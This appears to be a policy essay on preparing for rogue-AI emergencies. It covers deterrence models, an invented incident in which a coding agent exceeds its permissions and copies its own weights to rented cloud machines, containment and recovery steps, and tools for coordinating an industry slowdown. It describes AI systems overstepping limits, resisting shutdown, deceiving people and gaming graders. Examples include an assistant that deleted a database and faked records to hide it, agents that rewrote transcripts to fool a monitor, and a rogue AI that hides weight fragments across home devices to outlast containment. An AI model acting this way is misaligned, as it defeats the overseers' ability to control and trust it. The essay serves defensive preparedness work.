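Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations, one of these precedents, still lags behind their commitments. Mengesha takes this as a reason to start early, since it takes years to turn an agreement into trained staff and working channels. A sceptic could reasonably take it as a reason to expect less from an AI agreement. Both can be right, and it is probably sensible to copy the modest parts of the precedents first, such as shared terms and duty officers who know each other's phone numbers.

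### Plans, authority and trust take time to build

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional emergency that shows why clear reporting channels matter. A company uses a new model to automate its AI research because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Research speeds up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to break out of the company's systems and copy itself to a remote data centre, and the testers doubt that they could tell if it were lying about its intentions. A few worried employees could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

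An emergency call takes minutes, but somebody must already have set up the line and trained the person who answers it. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors who work inside AI companies, written plans that specify when they take effect, and regular drills. They also want the US government to decide which agency is responsible for what, because an AI emergency could involve several departments. The Institute for Security and Technology advises organisations to have their technical staff and executives agree on a response before an AI system crosses a critical threshold.

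Trust may be even harder to build at short notice. If one country asks another to shut down a data centre because a rogue AI is running there, officials in the second country have to decide within hours whether the request is honest or an attempt to sabotage a competitor. They are more likely to believe people they have worked with before, or evidence of a kind both sides have already agreed to accept.

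Some people who are very pessimistic about a late response also accept this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a superintelligence would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their 2025 book, argues that people must start mobilising now, partly because humanity is bad at responding to shocks. If a fairly weak AI caused a disaster, governments would probably use the opportunity to stop the race to superintelligence only if people were already worried about superintelligence.

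Britain could impose its Covid-19 lockdown very quickly because an earlier Parliament had already granted the authority. The lockdown law took effect the moment the health secretary signed it, without prior debate in Parliament, according to Counsel's *How a state of emergency became an emergency state*, an article in a magazine for barristers. The health secretary was using powers from a 1984 Act, so the speed of the response does not show that governments can improvise. A minister who wanted to shut down data centres would need a similar law already in place.

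The speed also caused problems. Local Government Lawyer's *UK Government “misrepresented” the law and eluded parliamentary oversight* reports that the House of Lords Constitution Committee found the government had misrepresented the law several times when announcing new restrictions, and that its relations with parts of English local government had become strained. Ministers could issue orders overnight, but they struggled to explain them accurately and to keep the cooperation of the local officials they relied on. Writing broad emergency powers in advance does not remove these problems, and may make them worse unless the same law also specifies who checks how ministers use those powers.

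This preparation makes the most difference when an emergency leaves people time to act but not to build institutions, probably hours to weeks. Planners could still prepare for the wrong emergency, and rehearsals are one inexpensive way to find that out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to an AI crisis.

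### The same preparations help against other dangers

A company that makes its own models safe does not make anyone else's safe. Criminals can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, foreign spies can steal a model that its developer never meant to release, and a careless competitor can skip safety work. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* calls the safeguards on models "notoriously brittle" and says that open models are not far behind the best commercial ones and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and modify open models with very little oversight, so a warning system that relies on developers' reports would miss them.

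A careless developer can also make others less careful. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to relax its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of capability without them. That is understandable in a competitive business, but it makes one company's caution depend partly on everybody else's. Governments have been slow to respond. In 2024, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* argued that their efforts lacked the means to prevent misuse and recklessness and barely addressed autonomous systems.

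Wasil and colleagues designed their recommendations for three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign government that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Much of the work is the same for all three. Employees could use the same hotline to report a deceptive model or a suspicious colleague, and an inspector could notice strange behaviour in a model or poor security around its weights. Officials don't have to know which threat is most likely, or even believe in rogue AI, to set up these measures.

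The overlap is largest at the beginning of an emergency, when people are working out what has happened and who is in charge. After that, different emergencies need different responses. Switching off a data centre might stop a rogue AI, but a country needs vaccines and hospitals to deal with a virus that somebody has already released. Police also can't arrest a rogue AI the way they would a thief. The argument therefore strongly supports hotlines, inspectors, drills and clear lines of authority, but it gives much weaker support to specialised measures such as a plan to disconnect a country's networks. The risk of rogue AI itself has to justify those measures.

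### Credible containment might deter an AI system

Gruetzemacher suggests that good preparations could prevent some emergencies from starting. An AI system trying to escape human control might first estimate its chances of success. Strong containment would lower those chances and make a takeover harder to plan. But the threat of a shutdown would have to be credible, and a capable AI system could work out whether a government would carry it out. Food reserves and backup power make officials readier to order a shutdown, so they would also strengthen deterrence.

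We can write the system's choice as a simple comparison, using terms from *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying claims that an AI system is safe. It makes an attempt if

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(caught) > U(default)

Here p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, U is how much it values each outcome, and U(default) is how much it values continuing to behave. Suppose the system values success at 100, getting caught at 0 and behaving at 20. It will make an attempt only if it estimates its chance of success at above 20%. Containment plans that reduced its estimate from 30% to 10% would deter it.

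The same comparison shows how deterrence can fail. If the system expects its developer to delete or retrain it anyway, behaving might also be worth 0, and then any chance of success is worth taking. In the forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one commenter describes a system that tries to escape despite having only a 1% chance, because it has little to gain by waiting. The commenter thought something like this had about a 5% chance of happening. *Safety Cases* raises the related problem of an AI system with enormous ambitions. If success were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the system in the example would act on any chance above 0.2%.

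How much an AI values future reward also affects whether it would confront humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned agent that can give up a fixed amount of reward to confront humans and remove the risk that they shut it down. Raising that amount makes confrontation worthwhile for fewer agents, but in the model most misaligned agents still try to avoid shutdown. A simplified calculation shows the effect of patience. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and faces a 1% risk of shutdown each time. If it values each step at 90% of the one before, removing the risk is worth less than 1 to it. If it values each step at 99% of the one before, removing the risk is worth about 50. Having to give up 10 to confront humans would therefore deter the first agent but not the second.

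One answer, proposed by the research organisation Forethought, is to pay AI systems to cooperate and train them to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a small, likely payment to a gamble on enormous power. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe in return for cooperating. A strongly risk-averse AI with the same chance would settle for about $394 in total, or 10 cents a day, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay. By the same formula, containment that halved its chance of a successful takeover would reduce the price to about $67. But if it thought that rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay, no offer would be enough. Developers would also have to instil risk aversion in a system whose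 other goals they had failed to control. Forethought thinks this is feasible because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

Deterrence depends on detection, because a system that expects to go unnoticed has no reason to fear containment. There is little evidence so far that the prospect of punishment deters AI systems. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, found no counterpart in the record to classical deterrence, in which offenders hold back because they expect a penalty. It did find parallels to offenders who change how they break the rules instead of stopping. In one case, Anthropic found that grading pressure on a model's written reasoning had "substantially damaged" people's ability to monitor it. This suggests that the threat of punishment could teach AI systems to hide, although the result concerns penalties during training,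 and a system that understood a containment plan might behave differently.

Deterrence might also make the eventual emergency worse. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that if weaker systems never rebelled, people would lose their warning shots, and the first rebellion would come from a system too powerful to stop. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That answers the objection for systems that accept payment, but not for a system that responds to containment by delaying its rebellion.

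Deterrence is also in tension with secrecy, because an AI system can be deterred only by a response it knows about. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that developers already train models on public discussions of how to detect and counter them, which it compares to handing war plans to an adversary. Governments could perhaps announce that they have strong containment measures but keep the details secret, as they do with some weapons.

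*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that deterrence would work on a powerful rogue AI, because such a system may not fear what people and governments fear. It still recommends putting dedicated response teams and resources in place in advance. These would be useful even against a system that had ignored every threat, so the case for containment doesn't depend on deterrence working.

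## What an emergency response to rogue AI would consist of

Any response team would have to take several steps in order. Gruetzemacher uses a sequence close to the standard one for computer security incidents: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, neutralise the threat and recover. Somebody also has to escalate, that is, pass the decision to people with the power to take stronger measures.

An invented incident shows how the steps fit together. An AI developer uses an agent to speed up the developer's training software. The agent can run code, read the company's stored models and open accounts with cloud companies. On a Friday evening, an engineer sets it a speed target that it cannot reach with the machines it has. Overnight, the agent rents more machines from two cloud companies, copies its weights onto them and starts more agents there. These agents take freelance programming work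 to pay for still more machines. One of the cloud companies also runs ordering systems for hospitals and supermarkets, and scheduling software for a regional electricity company.

### Limiting exposure beforehand

This incident would be easiest to stop before Friday. Stix and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying an AI system review its deployment context, affordances and permissions. They focus on these because researchers don't agree on which capabilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control, whereas a deployer can already check what a system has access to.

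The deployment context is where a system works and what it does there. An AI that scans and transliterates old documents for an army is in a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people had time to respond. They count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes, so the agent in the invented incident is in a high-stakes context even though it only works on software. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

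Permissions can narrow an affordance, which is a way an AI can affect the world. For example, an AI with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. The deployer should ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else it would make possible. A coding agent probably shouldn't be able to open cloud accounts, because an engineer could give it a fixed number of computers to test its code.

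That limit would have prevented the incident, though it would also have caused some delay whenever the agent really needed more machines. Stix and colleagues accept that more capable systems may find ways around such limits. The agents in the Hugging Face breach already did, so relying on limits alone would be unwise.

### Detection

The developer and the cloud companies will probably see the first signs, but their usual alarms might miss them. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) explains that conventional alarms respond to errors, such as crashes and missed service targets, while a harmful action by an agent may produce no error. In the invented incident, the copying succeeds and the cloud companies are paid. To notice a problem, somebody has to understand what the agent did, not just whether it worked.

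The Institute for Security and Technology proposes borrowing a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. The method distinguishes *indicators*, behaviours to watch for, from *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. The institute's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift (a gradual weakening of alignment during use). Unauthorised resource acquisition is among the easier to spot, because it can leave traces such as unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission. The Friday night transfer would be an indication of it.

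The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. At Level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use, and at Level 3, consistent patterns appear, or two indicators appear in the same system. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

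It is unclear how many of these signs a level requires, and one small incident can show several of them. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute links this case to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, together with the concealment and harm, seem to put it at Level 4, or "severe". Stix and colleagues classify the same incident as a "deviation", too minor to count as a loss of control. The levels are more useful for describing how worried people should be about AI in general than for deciding what a duty officer should do.

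AI companies' policies would not help the officer much either. Somani and colleagues found a lack of clear emergency thresholds and no consensus on the best warning signs. They also warn that models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Two companies could therefore see the same transfer and respond quite differently without breaking their own rules.

Detection can also miss behaviour that nobody has imagined. The institute warns about these "unknown unknowns", and about systems that act faster than people can respond. Looking beyond the companies' logs should help a little. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a group of incidents linked to Russian military intelligence that came to light through intelligence analysis, journalism and independent audits rather than data from the AI systems.

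### Verification

A sensitive alarm will often be wrong. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day, one of which is a real escape. If it mistakenly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, staff will receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. At this stage, a false alarm only takes up some of their time, provided that they don't start ignoring the monitor.

During verification, responders have to establish whether the event is real and whether a person is behind it. On Saturday morning, the developer's security staff see a large outgoing transfer and a set of new cloud accounts. Someone stealing the model would leave much the same traces, and so might an engineer who made a backup without telling anyone. The staff can read the agent's logs, question the engineers and suspend the original agent, but they need the cloud companies' help to inspect the rented machines.

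If responders mistake the agent for a foreign thief, the consequences could be much worse than lost time. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, players had to advise the US president on a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which would be very difficult to combine with an assertive response against China.

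The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Suspending the new cloud accounts in the invented incident would be one such measure. It would stop either a thief or an escaped agent from using those machines, and if an engineer had made a backup, the company could apologise afterwards.

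Waiting usually brings better evidence, but it also gives the agents time to spread. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may be easier to recognise than smaller ones. That is probably right, but by the time an incident is unmistakable, the less disruptive measures may no longer work. A good plan would allow minimally disruptive, reversible steps on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for anything that could hurt the public.

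### Escalation

By Saturday afternoon, the staff think that the agent acted without instructions. They need the cloud companies to switch off machines that nominally belong to paying customers, and somebody has to be responsible for asking. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* points out that responsibility for an agent's harmful action might lie with the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of the tool it used or the manager who approved it. The usual ways of assigning responsibility do not settle the question. Everyone could spend the afternoon assuming that somebody else had contacted the cloud companies.

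Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The law would not necessarily require a call by Saturday evening. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's code of practice gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. So far, neither such a risk nor such a disruption has clearly arisen.

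A rule based only on damage would also miss the early stages of an escape. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* tested its proposed criteria on ten incidents. In one, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. This harmed one person at most, but it was classed as an "alert", presumably because of what the behaviour might mean in a more capable system. In another, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this much deadlier case because the AI had not contributed to the attack.

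People often leave an AI system running even after harm has occurred. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of recorded AI incidents, found that some kind of stop followed 31.7% of 120 incidents involving autonomous agents and 17.6% of 883 involving systems that do not act on their own. The higher rate for agents is somewhat reassuring. But the record as a whole consists mainly of deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms, so it is a weak guide to what officials would do about an escaped model.

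For an adversarial system, Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval from a higher level of authority. For example, a security manager could suspend an agent, but only a head of government could shut down a power grid. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where such ladders help countries signal their resolve. Gruetzemacher's ladder is meant to keep the response proportionate and make clear who may approve it. It fails if approval takes longer than the agents need to spread, so everyone who approves measures needs deputies for when they are asleep or unreachable.

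### Containment

Containment can succeed even if some copies survive, as long as they cannot operate freely. Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to function on a global scale:

- **data centres**, which run its copies
- **networks**, which connect the copies to one another and to the rest of the world
- **autonomous robots**, which let it act physically
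- **production**, such as the factories that could replace its hardware
- **power**, which all the others need

The list is ordered roughly by how much collateral damage shutting down each item would cause, from least to most. A system might survive locally with only some of these items, for instance in one building with its own generator. The escaped agents in the invented incident have no robots or factories, so responders should concentrate on data centres and networks.

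Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes of severity, with different measures for adversarial and accidental incidents.

| Class | Adversarial: people authorise each step | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| **0**: no significant restrictions beyond a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast agents can act, checkpoints that require a person |
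| **1**: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdown of computing clusters and parts of networks, with international help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| **2**: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

The response may jump from Class 0 to Class 1. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to involve only two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely. Developers are therefore likely to be the only ones who can keep an adversarial incident within Class 0. In the invented incident, it is too late for that by Saturday night. The developer suspends the original agent, but copies are running at both cloud companies. On Sunday, the government orders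 the companies to disconnect the regions that host them, which also takes down the ordering systems for hospitals and supermarkets.

#### Circuit breakers and authorised escalation

Other industries have long used circuit breakers, which interrupt a dangerous chain of events and give people time to investigate. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and close early if it falls 20%. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, inserts control rods within seconds when a safety reading goes out of range. Power grids disconnect equipment automatically when their frequency becomes abnormal.

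The same approach could work for AI agents that set one another off. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests monitoring for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The response might start with slowing particular agents down and end with pausing all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give people and other agents longer to respond. It also notes that when agents belong to several organisations, no single organisation can control the whole system. A breaker that covers only one company's agents might leave the other companies' agents running.

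It is harder to build a circuit breaker for AI than for a stock exchange or a reactor. Everyone can see the S&P 500, and engineers know which temperatures are dangerous, but nobody has an equally good measure of when AI agents are getting out of control. A breaker should also fail safe, which for Gruetzemacher means that it disconnects the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This makes sense for a trading program, but disconnecting software that keeps a hospital supplied is also dangerous, so the hospital needs another way to order medicine before anyone installs the breaker.

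Adversarial incidents need human judgment because a capable system can adapt to a fixed rule. It might keep its activity just below the threshold, or trip a circuit breaker to cause a damaging shutdown. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to authorise measures against such a system and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, whereas a circuit breaker should reset quickly. Circuit breakers are politically easier to introduce now because they resemble existing safety mechanisms.

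The decision to make a measure automatic should probably depend more on the harm the measure would do than on the type of incident, since responders may not know the type at first. Automatically freezing an agent that starts copying model weights makes sense whether it is malfunctioning or scheming, while automatically cutting a city's power rarely does in either case. Gruetzemacher largely agrees about power cuts, because false alarms would be so harmful, but allows for Class 2 breakers with extreme thresholds in case an AI system has left people unable to act.

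### When a shutdown is worth the cost

A false alarm does more harm when the response is more severe. If the transfer on Friday turns out to be a backup, the developer loses perhaps a day's work by suspending the accounts. Disconnecting two cloud regions interrupts deliveries to hospitals and shops that have nothing to do with AI, and Gruetzemacher warns that digital disruptions lasting days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. A mistaken Class 2 shutdown would do the most harm, since a global one could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

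Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of containment only when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the containment itself. Officials also have to consider the chance that they are wrong. In simplified form, a shutdown is worth ordering if

p × D > C

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, D is the damage the shutdown would prevent if the threat is real, and C is the cost of the shutdown.

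Suppose investigators find suspicious programs on an electricity company's computers. They think there is a 40% chance that escaped agents put them there and are about to wreck the region's grid, which would do $100 billion of damage. Officials could prevent this by shutting down the region's power and networks for three days. If hospitals have little generator fuel and shops have little food, the shutdown would cost $60 billion. It would be worth ordering only if the threat were at least 60% likely to be real, so officials should wait. If the region has prepared food stocks, medicines and backup power, the same shutdown might cost $15 billion. The threshold would then fall to 15%, and officials should order the shutdown.

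| | Cost of shutdown | Probability needed | Best choice at 40% | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared region | $60 billion | 60% | Wait | $40 billion |
| Prepared region | $15 billion | 15% | Shut down | $15 billion |

Preparation also helps when containment works badly. If the shutdown would prevent only half the damage, both thresholds double. The prepared region should still act at 40%, while the unprepared one should not act even if it is certain, because the shutdown would do more damage than it prevented.

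But a prepared region will have more unnecessary shutdowns. If an alarm has a 40% chance of being real, it is false six times in ten, and people who have needlessly spent three days without electricity may not cooperate next time. Deaths are also hard to express in dollars, and the 40% estimate could be badly wrong. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to stockpile than for deciding whether to shut down during an emergency.

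Gruetzemacher thinks food may be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no country has acted on their work. Medicine and energy need attention too, and a loss of natural gas would be especially dangerous in a cold winter. A targeted shutdown would also limit the harm. The players in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems, but did not know which these were or whether the government could switch them off. A useful plan would list these systems in advance, with the names of the people who can switch them off by hand.

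### Threat neutralisation

Shutting a system down does not necessarily make it safe. When the 2011 earthquake struck Japan, the running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. The fuel kept producing heat, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Containing a rogue AI could leave a similar danger, because copies of it may still exist after the machines running it are shut down.

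If officials lift containment too early, any surviving copies of the AI will regain the computers and connections they were using before. If responders have removed 999 of 1,000 copies, and the remaining one can double its numbers every day once the networks return, there will be more than 1,000 copies again after ten days. An adversarial system might also have learned from its first attempt.

Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue AI could prepare to outlast containment. It would split its weights among many home computers and phones and leave behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggested that officials were relaxing containment, the program would reassemble the weights and restart the system. The restarted system might be very slow, and gaining access to so many devices would take long-term planning. But responders would have trouble ruling out such a plan, because they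 would see no activity while it was working.

In the invented incident, the developer gives the cloud companies a way to recognise its model's weights, and they erase every copy they find. Security staff at the electricity company check its machines. This work requires many computer owners to cooperate, and the government may have no legal power to search a private computer on the chance that it holds part of a model. AI built to hunt down other AI might help, but Gruetzemacher treats it as hypothetical. Replacing the affected hardware would give much greater confidence that no copies remain, but it would be enormously expensive if they had spread widely.

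Accidents are usually easier to deal with. If two companies' agents have been driving each other's prices up, the companies may only need to break the link between the agents. Even so, Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until people have verified that the danger has passed.

The pressure to reconnect grows every day because the containment is hurting people. Officials could leave part of it in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks, and begin recovery while it remains. Good supplies help officials keep a shutdown going as well as start one, because officials would be less tempted to risk reconnecting if hospitals and shops could manage for another week.

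### Recovery

The operators of power grids, networks and hospitals carry out most of the recovery, while governments decide which services to restore first. They need to know which systems are clean and which ones depend on others. In the invented incident, the electricity company restarts the grid under manual control, the hospitals and supermarkets regain their ordering systems, and the cloud regions reopen in safe mode. If engineers reconnected everything at once, they might have trouble telling a surviving agent's activity from the ordinary problems of a restart.

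Players in one run of the exercise pointed out that a widespread rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that responders needed. Engineers would then want a separate way to check that an instruction to reconnect came from the person in charge. Gruetzemacher suggests a physical safeguard for power systems that would require two people to authenticate in person before a restart.

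Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery not only by its speed but also by how able it leaves people to change course later. A government that restored the grid quickly but kept its emergency powers would therefore have done badly. Erasing machines too soon could also destroy the evidence of how the incident began. In this scenario, investigators trace the incident to an impossible target and an agent that could open cloud accounts, and the developer removes that ability before letting any agent use its training software again.

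## Tools and agreements that help rival groups coordinate

The invented incident might have ended sooner if the developer and the two cloud companies had already agreed on what to do. Broader coordination could prevent some emergencies, if rival companies or countries could agree to slow down, check that the others were doing so, and keep to the deal when that became difficult. Rivals rarely manage this on their own. Some researchers want to use AI to help them coordinate, and many people inside AI companies want governments to step in.

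### AI tools for reaching and checking agreements

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools people might be able to build fairly soon. AI can read far more than a human negotiator, and rivals might let a secure AI intermediary see information they would never show each other.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it does | What it gives back |
|---|---|---|---|
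| **Fast facilitation** | Background documents and short private interviews with 3 to 300 people | Maps where they agree and disagree | Proposals that people can approve or send back |
| **Automated negotiation** | What each party wants, told privately to its own AI delegate | Searches, through a neutral mediator, for deals that all the parties would accept | A proposed deal and an explanation of the trade-offs |
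| **Arbitration** | A contract and each side's evidence | Considers the dispute from several points of view | A reasoned ruling, open to appeal |
| **Background networking** | Profiles of what people want and can offer | Searches for promising matches | Suggested introductions |
| **Structured transparency** | An institution's internal records and public statements | Looks for contradictions | Warnings to an oversight body, without the records |
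| **Confidential monitoring** | One party's private data, and questions that both parties have chosen | Investigates, and asks for anything that seems to be missing | A report to both parties, after which it deletes the data |
| **"Charter tech"** | The rules of an institution or treaty | Models who would gain power and how somebody could abuse the rules | Likely failures and safer wording |

Automated negotiation would help most when there are too many possible deals for people to search through. If countries must settle six issues with five options each, there are 15,625 possible packages, and each country may rank them differently. AI delegates could compare them all overnight. But a country might do better by misleading a mediator about what it wants. Forethought accepts that no system can remove this temptation without losing many good deals, and hopes to make it rare.

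Charter tech could find problems in an agreement before anyone signs it. For example, it could show that a treaty letting members leave at a week's notice might collapse the first time one member suspects another of cheating.

Forethought hasn't built prototypes of these designs. It thinks fast facilitation is close, because an experimental system, the Habermas Machine, did something similar in 2024. Confidential monitoring, which an agreement to slow down would need most, is much harder to build.

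### How two developers could verify a slowdown

Suppose companies A and B each use 64% of their computing power to make their models more capable, and both think progress is dangerously fast. They would like to cut the figure to 15%, but neither can see what the other's computers are doing. The table shows how much each company values a month of each outcome.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
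| **A slows down** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

A and B each do better that month by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the two companies hire a confidential monitor. Every month it examines their records and reports only whether either company exceeded 15%, so neither learns what the other was training. If one has cheated, the other goes back to racing.

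A company that looks a year ahead gets 36 by keeping the deal. If it cheats and the monitor catches it after a month, it gets 4 for that month and 2 for each of the other eleven, for a total of 26. The company gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than six months. The monitor can therefore be imperfect and somewhat slow, as long as it would catch cheating well before then.

False alarms could still ruin the deal. If the monitor wrongly reported cheating 5% of the time, the deal would have about a 46% chance of collapsing within a year even if both companies were honest. They should agree to inspect before retaliating. The monitor also has to cover every large group of chips each company uses, including rented ones.

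Verification helps only when both sides want the deal. If one side expects to win the race and thinks winning would be safe, it may prefer to race even if it could perfectly verify the other side's compliance with a slowdown.

The 64% figure comes from an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a real proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026). Under the proposal, AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and a cap would move some computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

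### Collusion, crime and coups

Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could help companies collude, criminals work together and small groups plot coups. A monitor that lets two companies check that both are keeping to a slowdown could also let them check that neither is undercutting the other's prices. Plotters currently run a serious risk that one of them will talk or back out, which helps protect everyone else. A tool that let them verify each other's loyalty would remove some of that protection.

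Forethought's answer is to develop only "defence-favoured" tools, which are chosen and designed to help society more than they help people who want to harm it. For example, a public consultation that anyone can inspect is hard to use for a coup. Forethought also argues that somebody will probably build these tools anyway, and that better coordination would help the rest of society resist the plotters.

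This principle is sensible, but it isn't yet clear from it which tools to build, and Forethought admits that it isn't sure. The most useful tool for a slowdown is also one of the easiest to abuse, because both uses depend on confidentiality. One partial solution for AI companies would be to send every monitoring report to a competition regulator as well. That wouldn't work for criminals, who would use a different monitor.

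### Tools that an AI system could compromise

If AI delegates negotiate for governments and AI monitors check the results, a misaligned AI could do a lot of damage by influencing them, as a reader of Forethought's essay pointed out. A co-author replied that many of the tools could run on fairly weak models, which are less capable of scheming, and that people could run older models alongside newer ones and investigate when their outputs differed. Comparing models should catch a single compromised one, but not a fault they all share. Another reader worried that a capable misaligned system might find weak, obedient models easy to recruit.

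An AI system could also falsify what the monitor reads. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents tried to trick an automated grader by changing the transcripts of their own activity, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A monitor that relied on a company's logs would be vulnerable to the same trick. Forethought's author suggested letting monitors explore for themselves, perhaps with cameras and robots, because a whole building is harder to fake than a file.

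The risk of compromise matters more for rogue AI than for most uses of the tools. Parties to a commercial dispute can go to court if a compromised arbitrator gets it wrong, but if a compromised monitor reports that a developer's agents are behaving, nobody may look again until it is too late. Human inspectors therefore seem worth their extra cost for monitoring, as do measurements that don't pass through the developer's own software, such as a data centre's electricity use.

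### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Proposals for AI companies to slow down together are older than these tools. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the time of GPT-4, proposed that developers pause together when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The proposal with the most support from inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

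The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign. Dean Ball and Leo Gao, both of OpenAI, signed it. Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan, while Gao called the situation "a deadly race". Nate Soares, who thinks only a halt would be adequate, complained that the statement was still "softpedaling".

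Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and the think tank IFP later put the total at over 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories are not representative of the industry. In an early count, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was notably absent.

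"Pacing" is still a vague term. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a particular place. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that no one knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack plans that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

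### Why competitors ask for outside help

The usual explanation for why companies ask a government to help slow them down is the prisoner's dilemma above, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the whole industry. Safety is also partly a public good, so each company would like the others to provide it. A law can bind companies that refuse to join a private deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave this as a reason to prefer regulation.

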